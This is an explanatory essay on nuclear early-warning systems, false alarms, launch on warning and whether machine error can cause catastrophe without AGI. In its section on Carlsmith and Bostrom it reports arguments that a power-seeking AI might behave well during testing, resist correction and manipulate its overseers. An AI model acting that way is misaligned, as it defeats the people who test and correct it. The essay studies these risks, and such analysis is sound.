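# Over-reliance on machine recommendations in nuclear and other military decisions, and whether the danger requires AGI or superintelligence

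## How a missile warning reaches a decision, and what general intelligence means

Nuclear-armed states rely on machines to watch for attack. The United States has done so since the early 1960s, when a line of radars first gave its commanders about fifteen minutes' notice of incoming missiles. Its officers have had to judge how far to trust their screens ever since. If they or the president they advise act on a false report and nobody corrects it in time, they could start a nuclear war. Much of the writing about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) starts with a future machine that equals or outdoes people at almost everything. Cold War early-warning computers were nothing like that. Does a machine have to be very intelligent to be very dangerous if people act on its output?

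### The warning chain

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is still one of the fullest public accounts of the American early-warning system (the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect a missile attack and report it). Hart and Goldwater, both US senators, wrote it for the Senate Armed Services Committee after military computers had twice shown an attack that was not happening.

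In their account, infrared satellites would detect a real attack first, by the heat of the burning rocket motors. The system compared that heat pattern with those of Soviet missiles it had observed before. Next, the ground radar PAVE PAWS, built to find missiles fired from submarines, would detect them within minutes of launch, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, an older line of ground radars, would detect land-based intercontinental missiles several minutes later. Computers analysed the readings and sent the results to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland.

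The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent data directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent out its own analysis of possible submarine-launched attacks, so duty officers elsewhere could compare two separate computations. Data from all the other sensors went only to NORAD. An officer at the Pentagon had only NORAD's analysis of that data, which made an error in NORAD's processing harder to catch.

Hart and Goldwater called dual phenomenology a fundamental feature of the design. It means confirming a launch with two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, such as heat and radar reflection. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but they are much less likely to produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. A second infrared satellite is a weaker check, since the same thing may cause a false detection in both. But dual phenomenology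 guards only against sensing errors. The computers that combine the data and the links that carry the results come after both kinds of sensor, and a fault there can put missiles on a display when neither satellite nor radar has detected any.

People assessed warnings in a series of conference calls. Any sign of a threat, or merely ambiguous data, led to a *missile display conference* among the duty officers at the four posts. These were frequent, because a system sensitive enough to detect every launch also picks up many other things. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If a threat seemed possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. They tried to establish what the threat was, and they could order early steps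 to protect the forces, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off. If the threat persisted, officers would convene a *missile attack conference*, which added the president and all the remaining senior officials. Nobody had ever convened one when the senators reported.

Hart and Goldwater found this arrangement reassuring. They wrote that the country depended on computers but was not controlled by them, because trained people judged the data at every step. They also wanted the officers who decide whether an attack is under way to stay separate from those who run the response. Nobody they interviewed disagreed, though they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

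Much of the equipment has changed since, but dual phenomenology remains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the United States began deploying a new generation of infrared satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, in 2011 to replace the 1970s design, and is already developing their successors. The best public source on procedure is probably a redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which now directs the nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) examines it closely in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, but warns that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction uses different names for the conferences ("National Event" and "National Threat"). It divides warning into detection, which picks an event out of background noise; discrimination, which sorts threatening events from harmless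 ones; and notification, which sends the result to command centres.

The old trade-off between missing a launch and reporting a false one also remains. According to the instruction, the balance can be adjusted, but no setting eliminates false reports. The same satellites are used to warn of short-range missiles aimed at troops in a war zone and of attacks on the American homeland. For the short-range missiles, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Warning of an attack on the homeland has to be "unambiguous", which Hayes considers unrealistic given what information is usually like in a crisis.

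### Launch on warning

The early-warning system is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. A false warning is so dangerous because of launch on warning, the option of firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. This option is attractive because missiles in silos cannot move and the adversary knows where they are, so a president who waits for proof may lose them.

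The National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records, traces launch on warning in American planning back to the late 1950s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the same thing "launch under attack". Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the policy, thought the two differed in practice because commanders planning to launch under attack had to wait for confirmation. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, supported the option because it would make a strike on American silos look risky to Moscow. William Odom, on Carter's national security staff, wanted to cancel it. He argued in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would land on empty Soviet silos. He lost the argument, and a later directive under President Reagan said that the United States would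 not rely irrevocably on launching on warning but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would. This kind of deterrence works only if the missiles can be launched within minutes, and that readiness also means a false alarm could trigger a launch.

Only the president can order a launch. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper and finds it reaffirmed in the Pentagon's 2024 guidance. A Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority sets out the steps. The president joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who assess the attack and explain the options. He chooses a prepared plan or, if there is time, asks for another. He identifies himself with a personal code, and Strategic Command carries out the order. Neither the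 military nor Congress can overrule him, although doubts about an order's legality would probably lead to consultation. The president is also among the people furthest from the raw data, because software has processed a warning and several officers have interpreted it before he hears of it.

The president is not obliged to fire. Dumbacher stresses in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that he may "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, especially submarines, and that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed this. Defenders of the prompt-launch option add that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. They may well be right, but this is a prediction about how someone would reason under extreme stress, and the procedures do not guarantee it. The policy may also change. The Pentagon is conducting its first broad review of nuclear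 strategy since 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

Russian practice differs, and the public record on it is thin. The National Security Archive found that Soviet leaders at first thought their warning systems were too poor to support a quick launch and planned around other options, including retaliating after absorbing a strike. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the sensors improved, and remarks by President Putin in 2018 strongly suggest that it still is. There is no good reason to assume that the Russian chain has the same conferences or cross-checks as the American one. China may also be moving toward launch on warning, a shift that Gebara (2026) described in written testimony to the US House of Representatives.

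### Detecting, recommending and acting

A machine can do three jobs along such a chain. It can *detect* and report an event, such as a hot plume over a missile field. It can *recommend*, analysing data and offering a person an assessment or a course of action, which the person may accept or reject. Software that does this is called a decision support system. Or it can *act*, starting something without waiting for a person.

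AI is already close to being used in missile detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could match a suspected launch against known infrared signatures, or detect when a sensor begins to malfunction. These tools might make warnings more accurate, but Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is different from judging a threat. The same plume could come from a test, a satellite launch or the start of a war, and telling them apart may depend on political and military circumstances that are not in the sensor data.

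A recent Pentagon request for bids illustrates the recommending role. In its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation, with responses due in September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asks industry for AI that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats, attributes events to particular actors, and issues alerts with a confidence score. Results should reach the display within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The unit also wants the system to show its reasoning and the origin of its data, which would help only if the operator had time to examine them.

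The same document also covers acting on alerts, which it says should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A human in the loop must decide before an action happens. A human on the loop usually means someone who supervises and can step in. An automated workflow proceeds without waiting for a human. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project in missile defence, where crews short of interceptors must quickly choose what to shoot at. Automation in missile defence is very different from automating a nuclear launch.

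American officials accept AI in the systems that support a decision to use nuclear weapons, but not in making the decision itself. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including warning and detection, but that "pressing the button" must stay with the president. Washington has publicly pledged to keep that decision in human hands. The nearest thing to a precedent for automating it is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a partly automated system meant to transmit a retaliatory order even if an attack had killed the leadership.

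McGuire's distinction is clear in principle but can blur in an operations room, because an organisation can require a particular action whenever a machine detects something. Hart and Goldwater found that until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on *any* indication of missile attack. The computer only reported and a person gave the order, but the instructions left that person little to decide. Delegation, in the sense of letting a machine's output settle a question, doesn't require an autonomous weapon. It can also happen without a rule, when people in practice stop checking the output.

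Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. For example, a program that only identifies whether an infrared plume comes from a missile is narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human ability in nearly every field. These terms depend on both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. A chess engine that beats every living player is still narrow AI rather than superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

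Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, observes that the traditional arguments tie catastrophe to AGI or superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a superintelligence told to make paperclips, which might eliminate humanity so that nobody can switch it off. Kasirzadeh notes that some writers accept that a narrow system could be enough if its abilities were extreme. A warning computer that shows missiles where there are none has no remarkable abilities, but it has influence because of its place in the warning system and who is watching its display.

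Kasirzadeh is also writing about *existential* catastrophe, meaning extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The threshold for great harm in the nuclear case is lower, since a war that killed tens of millions of people would count as great harm even if civilisation eventually rebuilt.

The large language models of 2026, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data, are general-purpose. A single model can write software, work through research mathematics and summarise an intelligence file, often at or above the level of an expert. Whether the best of them already count as AGI depends largely on the definition used. Armed forces also use advanced AI. Agahi reports that the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Any account of dangerous machine advice therefore has to cover everything from a 1980 message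 processor that could do little more than fill in a count of missiles to a frontier model that can produce fluent arguments for its conclusions. If the message processor could have helped to start a war, the danger does not require general intelligence, though a frontier model might increase or reduce it.

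## The argument that an AI of limited ability can cause a catastrophe

The claim that a machine as limited as a 1980 message processor could help to kill millions of people rests on four premises:

1. Some decisions can kill millions of people.
2. A machine's output can be badly wrong about something that matters to such a decision.
3. People may act on that output, or a procedure may make them act on it.
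4. Nothing may correct the error before the action becomes irreversible.

If all four hold for the same decision on the same occasion, a wrong output can lead to millions of deaths. They have to hold together because, for example, a bad weather forecast and a president's power to launch missiles create a danger only if someone consults the forecast when deciding whether to launch.

An order to launch nuclear missiles satisfies the first premise. The second requires only ordinary fallibility, such as the failure of a single computer chip in 1980. Strategic Air Command's old standing instructions about its bombers come close to satisfying the third, though alerting bombers is a long way from launching missiles. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model with no tools of its own can still do damage because a well-meaning user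 follows its mistaken recommendation or another program carries it out unchecked.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because people correct most machine errors before they do much harm. Errors involving nuclear weapons are unusually hard to correct. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, and the country it is heading for has no reason to wait for an explanation before responding. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relays a warning that an accident with military AI would be extremely hard to de-escalate if another state mistook it for aggression. States normally clear up misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. The paper argues that AI in military decision-making can undermine this process, presumably because it is hard to show a suspicious rival why the software acted as it did.

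All of this concerns what *can* happen. How likely it is depends on three further quantities, which multiply:

chance of disaster = chance of a serious error × chance that people act on it × chance that nothing then stops them

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system gives a convincing false alarm of an attack once a decade. If one such alarm in a thousand led to a launch, there would be an accidental war about once in ten thousand years. If one in twenty did, there would be one about every two hundred years. The four premises are compatible with either figure, so a person can accept them without thinking that such a war is likely.

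None of the argument's premises requires general intelligence or any particular level of ability. A more capable system could still affect every term in the multiplication, since it might make fewer errors, persuade people more easily, or help them spot a mistake.

### A random number generator that officers must obey

As an extreme example, a command post could have a display connected to a random number generator. Once an hour, the device draws a whole number between 1 and 100,000. If the number is 1, the display shows "ATTACK", and the officers on duty have orders to launch their missiles whenever they see that word. The device has no sensors, no information about the world and no goals. The chance of a launch in the first year is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^8,760, or about 8%. Over ten years it is about 58%.

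If the generator were replaced with a superintelligence that analyses data from every sensor on Earth, but was connected to a display that nobody looks at, nothing it showed there could start a war. It might find another way to influence events, such as persuading an engineer to connect it to something else, but that would take considerable ability. The random number generator needs no ability because all its influence comes from the officers' orders. Sienicki and Sienicki draw the same distinction between intelligence and authority, and add that a system can also have influence without formal permission, for example by swaying the person who makes the decision.

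No armed force would give such an order, and this qualifies the third premise. People trust warning computers because they usually work, for instance by detecting real missile tests. So in practice a machine probably does need some competence before anyone will go to war on its advice, but that competence can be very narrow, like a smoke detector's. Better performance means the machine makes fewer errors, but it also makes people less suspicious of the ones that remain. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

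### Serious harm, catastrophe and extinction

People who argue about AI risk often don't say how bad an outcome they mean. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. At least three conclusions need to be distinguished.

*Serious harm* ranges from a crashed airliner to the destruction of a city. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a *catastrophe* as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. *Extinction or permanent collapse* is an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki also count permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose any say over the future.

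The four premises support the first conclusion and nearly support the second. A mistaken strike that killed five million people would fall well short of 100 million deaths, so the second conclusion also requires assuming that the mistake would set off a large nuclear exchange. That is a small assumption to add, given the size of the American and Russian arsenals and the two countries' plans for retaliation.

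They do not support the third. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to show why survival, adaptation and rebuilding would all fail. Even a very long disruption is not necessarily permanent. They accept that a system can be dangerous without outperforming people at everything, but deny that this shows moderately capable systems could end humanity. Showing that would require a fifth premise about the effects of nuclear war, and the truth of that premise has little to do with AI.

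### Writers who expect danger from limited systems

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers make perhaps the bluntest version of the argument in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They warn that AI built into autonomous nuclear strike technology could behave unexpectedly and kill enormous numbers of people. They think a flawed and not very intelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which is just a list of conditions stored on tape. They conclude that superintelligence is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for AI to do real harm.

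The film is enough to show that a catastrophe does not require superintelligence. The essay's claim about likelihood has much less support. A crude system presumably makes more mistakes, but governments may also be slower to put it in charge of anything, and the essay estimates neither effect. The film's doomsday machine also acts by itself, whereas a warning computer depends on people who can refuse to act.

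Richards and colleagues ultimately want to show that extinction by a rogue superintelligence should not be a global priority. They argue that such a machine would first need things like a fully automated economy or control of weapons of mass destruction, and that people could intervene at each of these "checkpoints". Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints offer little protection, since a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. Nuclear warning poses a different problem for the checkpoint argument, because governments passed the main checkpoint decades ago, when they put computers into the warning chain and wrote procedures around them. The remaining checks are a few officers and a president who has minutes to decide.

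In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a less direct argument, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a *risk factor*. A risk factor may not destroy humanity's future by itself, but it makes such a disaster more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the standard example. They suggest that existing AI could be a risk factor for nuclear war by contributing to an arms race between nuclear states, or by changing how well each can protect its secrets and steal the other's. Either could make a first strike more likely.

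Their paper supports the view that AI could cause a catastrophe without being AGI, but it argues that AI could do so by worsening relations between states, without anyone believing a false alarm. This argument doesn't rely on the four premises. The evidence for it is thinner than the paper's diagram of causal pathways might suggest. They offer a hypothesis and largely set aside the ways AI could reduce the same risks, so they reach no conclusion about the net effect.

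Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligence causes one abrupt, enormous event. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's example of the second, set in 2040, convincing fakes, attacks on power grids through household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of earlier jobs worsen one another.

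A false missile warning doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it would be as abrupt as a decisive catastrophe but wouldn't involve a superintelligence. It fits best in the accumulative account, as the trigger. Officers who may treat a strange reading as a fault in a calm year might well believe it after months of sabotage and forged videos, even though the computer is no worse than before.

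In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) develops a similar idea, and explicitly assumes that no AI will pursue its goals without limit or try to conquer the world. The damage comes from interacting harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the spread of weapons. But Bales also assumes that AI will come to match or exceed people at a growing range of tasks, so the model still includes advanced AI, even without a rogue agent.

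Other arguments for catastrophe without machine agency have the same feature. A government or a small group could supply the aims and the strategy while a very capable but passive system did the hacking or the weapons research. This would be dangerous even if the system never formed a plan of its own, so a catastrophe may not need an agent. Whether it needs much ability is a separate question, because this system is very capable, whereas the random number generator has neither agency nor ability.

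### Why Carlsmith and Bostrom worry about capable agents

The best-developed opposing case is Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, science or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The argument does not require AGI or superintelligence, and Carlsmith notes that a specialised system of this kind could be very dangerous if it controlled automated weapons.

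Carlsmith's argument is roughly that by 2070 people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so, but that making them safe will be much harder than making them look safe enough to use. Some would therefore seek power in ways nobody intended, and this could grow until humanity permanently lost control. He put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to over 10% a year later.

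Carlsmith argues that the system has to seek power because otherwise it is much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened humanity as a whole. A system that isn't seeking power can do only as much harm as its existing position allows, and it will not resist when people try to stop it. Similarly, a plane crash or reactor meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination does not try to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up.

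A capable agent with the wrong objectives could interfere with attempts to correct it. If it would achieve more by being released, it has a reason to behave well during testing, so a good test result may be very weak evidence that it is safe. Engineers made bridges and aircraft safe partly by learning from collapses and crashes, but Carlsmith compares a power-seeking system to an engineered virus, which may already be spreading beyond anyone's control after the first serious mistake.

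Bostrom's argument is about superintelligence in particular and combines two ideas. The first is that a machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good aims. The second is that almost any goal gives the machine reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. If such a machine were also far more intelligent than people, it could anticipate how they would try to stop it, and perhaps manipulate them into not trying.

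Carlsmith and Bostrom offer a theory of the last of the four premises. Extinction requires correction to fail everywhere and permanently. Accidents rarely cause that kind of failure, because somebody eventually finds the fault and repairs it. No false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch. An intelligent opponent that works against every attempt at correction could at least explain permanent failure. This seems a good reason for writers concerned with extinction to concentrate on agents.

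The theory depends on whether capable systems would seek power. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that they tend to. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. If Thorstad is right, the formal support for the theory is weak. But Carlsmith's argument is mostly informal, and the failure of a proof would not show that such systems are safe.

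Carlsmith's reassurance about passive systems applies less well to nuclear warning. The first wrong action could be a full-scale launch, leaving no chance to contain the damage while it was still small. Carlsmith's reasoning remains a strong argument that a passive machine is unlikely to cause extinction, but it is a much weaker argument that one is unlikely to cause 100 million deaths.

### Weapons, survivors and hidden faults

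Someone might accept the four premises and still say that the danger comes from the weapons, since the random number generator and a faulty warning computer would be harmless without them. This objection has merit, because abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the danger completely, while better software could only reduce it.

But a disaster can have more than one necessary cause. To judge how much the machine adds, Bales suggests counting accidents against AI only if they are worse than those of the systems it replaces. They could be worse because AI is cheaper but makes more mistakes, or because it fails less often but on a larger scale. The comparison might also favour the machine. A country with missiles and no warning computers would have no false computer alarms, but its leaders might be more afraid of a surprise attack and readier to act on rumours. *Superintelligence and the Triple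 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also accepts that delegating to AI might make decisions more rational, but warns that automated nuclear decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Even if the weapons were entirely to blame, the danger would not require AGI.

A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, which is another objection to arguing from the four premises to extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause widespread famine, and they cite Ord for the possibility that this could lead to human extinction. That possibility is a reason for research, but it is hardly enough to show that extinction would follow. A war could also leave the survivors less able to cope with a later pandemic or some other threat, which would make it a risk factor in Ord's sense. None of this affects the conclusion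 about catastrophe, because a hundred million deaths would be catastrophic even if several billion people survived.

The objection closest to Carlsmith's own reasoning is that a fault people can notice differs in kind from an adversary that hides. This difference matters in practice. Engineers can test a faulty circuit repeatedly without making it better at passing the tests, and replacing it usually ends the problem. A deceptive agent may learn from the tests how to pass them, and the problem may continue even after the agent is replaced.

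However, the fourth premise requires only that an error stay hidden until people act. Sienicki and Sienicki write that human control depends on enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop what is happening. A clever adversary might attack all three, but a short deadline alone can leave too little time to respond. A fault that technicians would find by the next morning may be undetectable in the ten minutes people have to decide.

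The adversary could also be human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that AI could help a hostile state attack command and control systems, and that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that someone had already compromised its networks. An intruder who tampered with a simple warning computer would want to hide it. Officers who relied on that computer would then face a hidden, intelligent opponent, even though the computer itself had no aims.

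### Unnecessary does not mean less dangerous

The four premises describe one coherent way a limited machine could cause a catastrophe, which is enough to show that a catastrophe doesn't require general intelligence. Showing that limited machines are the *greater* danger would require estimates of how likely each kind of disaster is and how bad it would be. Carlsmith offers a rough probability of disaster from more capable AI, but the premises include none for limited machines. The outcomes also differ in severity, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, while most catastrophes would not.

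Richards and colleagues move fairly quickly from one claim to the other. They add that attention is finite, so prioritizing extinction may draw effort away from already well-documented harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that society can deal with AI risk by curbing familiar human failings such as carelessness and overconfidence. They agree that this would prevent much harm. But it does not follow that research on superintelligence is a waste, and working out which human failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios.

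Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from advanced AI and argue that they rest on substantially different assumptions, so that doubts about one are little reason to doubt the rest. Similarly, doubts about a takeover by a superintelligent computer are little reason to dismiss the danger of a false warning from a simple one, or the reverse.

The dangers may even make each other worse. One of the five risks is preventive war. A government that believed AGI would let a rival dominate the world might attack before the rival could finish building it, even if that belief was mistaken. During a standoff over AGI, officers would be watching for the kind of attack that a faulty warning computer might show them.

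## Why almost every warning of nuclear attack is false

The premise that a machine's output can be badly wrong is the easiest of the four to check, because NORAD counted how often its officers had to confer about a possible attack. They conferred thousands of times between January 1979 and June 1980, and no attack came. Bad equipment is only a small part of why so many warnings were false. The main reasons are what designers want from a warning system and how rare nuclear attacks are.

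### Missing a launch or raising a false alarm

An infrared satellite detects heat, and its designers have to choose how strong a signal must be, and how closely it must resemble a known missile's, before the system reports it. A threshold loose enough to catch almost every launch also lets through many fires and reflections, while one strict enough to filter out most of these may miss a real launch. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the two errors in their most extreme form, as failing to retaliate when an attack is real and retaliating when there is none. With a given set of sensors, making either error less likely makes the other more likely.

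At the first stage of warning, missing an attack is far worse than raising a false alarm. After a false alarm, duty officers at four command posts spend a few minutes on a call, whereas an undetected attack could destroy the bombers, the command posts and much of the warning system before anyone responded. So it makes sense to set a low threshold for warnings and have people sort through them, provided that they have time and that nothing irreversible happens while they do it.

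Designers can also try to list the harmless things that a system should ignore, but a list covers only what somebody has thought of or already encountered. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that the Air Force wanted its first missile-warning radars to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. In 1960 one of those radars, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The list has grown since then. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed mentions the aurora, solar glare and satellites already in orbit.

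### Eighteen months of alarms

Hart and Goldwater give counts for the 547 days from the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980:

| Type of conference | Number | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 3,703 | nearly seven a day |
| Missile display, possible threat | 147 | one every four days or so |
| Threat assessment | 4 | one every 137 days |
| Missile attack | 0 | never |

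The routine conferences dealt with harmless events, or with sensors that crews had moved or adjusted. Often a satellite had correctly detected something hot leaving the ground, and the warning was "false" only in the sense that nobody was attacking North America.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences also began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact point. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for troop training. Early in a missile's flight, the system can estimate only the area where the missile might land, called a threat fan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the White House that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

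The other two came from false data. On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack got into NORAD's live computer system. On 3 June 1980, a failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s in a routine message giving the number of missiles launched. Officers dismissed all four warnings before anyone convened a missile attack conference.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980, when the chip failed again. But the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the incident did not reach that level, and NORAD's annual figures also suggest there were only four such conferences.

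GAO considered the false-data incidents preventable. NORAD had by then set up a separate test centre for $16 million so that it would not have to test software on the live system. The auditors were less hopeful about preventing false warnings caused by real objects, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". False data may also have been more common than it seemed. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications fault might produce false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

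Alarms became more frequent as sensors improved. In the NORAD figures that Marsh collected, display conferences about possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. She attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. But there were only six threat assessment conferences in those seven years, none of them after 1980.

### What an alarm is worth

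How likely is it that a threat assessment conference signals a real attack? That depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen at all, before anyone considers a particular alarm. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Here P(attack | alarm) means the probability of an attack given that there has been an alarm. Four conferences in 547 days without an attack make P(alarm | no attack) about 0.0073 a day. If detection is nearly perfect, P(alarm | attack) is about 1. Nobody knows the daily probability of a nuclear attack, so the value used here is purely illustrative: one in a million, or roughly one attack in 2,700 years. The result is

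0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0073) ≈ 0.00014

So a threat assessment conference would signal a real attack about once in 7,300 times.

The alarm still raises the probability of an attack by a factor of about 137, but the starting probability was so low that the new one is low too. This is the probability before anyone checks the original sensor data or looks for a second detection. The same formula can be used to update it after each check.

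Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 a day, or about 3% over thirty days, which is how long American forces spent on raised alert during the Cuban missile crisis. An alarm from the same equipment would then signal a real attack about 12% of the time. Most alarms would still be false, but no president could safely ignore one.

Four conferences are a small sample. Using the six conferences of 1977 to 1983 instead changes the peacetime figure to about one in 2,350 and the crisis figure to about 30%. The peacetime conclusion still holds, but the crisis figure is very uncertain. A crisis could also change the rate of false alarms, since both sides would be moving forces and perhaps testing missiles.

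If engineers cut false alarms a hundredfold, one would come only about every 37 years, but with the peacetime prior, about 99% of alarms would still be false. This would greatly improve safety, because people would have a hundred times fewer occasions to act on a mistake. It would help an officer facing one of the remaining alarms much less, and the officer might also find that alarm harder to doubt after decades without a false one. False alarms would have to be as rare as attacks for even half of all alarms to be real.

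This result surprises engineers too. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes software for catching intruders who misuse a computer's built-in tools. Its developers got far more false positives than they expected, and eventually realised this was because real intrusions are rare. They still preferred to have analysts sift through false alarms than to risk missing an attack.

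NORAD seems to have taken the base rate roughly into account. According to Bruce Blair, it gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which quotes Blair's account in its appendix, assumes that the United States and Russia look for agreement between two kinds of sensor in calm periods but may accept one in a crisis.

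International tension is a good reason to think an attack is more likely, so intelligence should affect the assessment. But Blair's rule gives intelligence the same weight as a second detection. In the example above, a crisis plus one alarm produced a probability of 12%, which is hardly high confidence. Some procedural safeguards also loosen in a crisis. Hayes found that operators of the American system for short-range missile warnings must take two actions to release a report in peacetime, such as pressing the release button twice, but that the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis.

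### When two sensors share a cause

Dual phenomenology works because independent errors seldom coincide. Suppose a satellite and a radar each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a given period. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both give a false alarm in that period is 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that half of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, which occurs 1 time in 2,000 and always makes both sensors fail. Their remaining errors coincide only 1 time in 4,000,000, so both sensors err together about 1 time in 2,000, or 500 times as often as when they were independent. Half is only an illustration, but even if just 1% of errors had a shared cause, joint errors would be about eleven times as frequent as independence implies.

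Marsh estimated that two false alarms would overlap long enough for the United States to launch missiles by mistake at most once every 19,467 years, on average. She assumed one false alarm a year and calculated how often another would follow within 27 minutes. The estimate also assumes that the alarms are independent. If one in a hundred had a cause that set off both kinds of sensor, such an overlap would happen about once a century on average.

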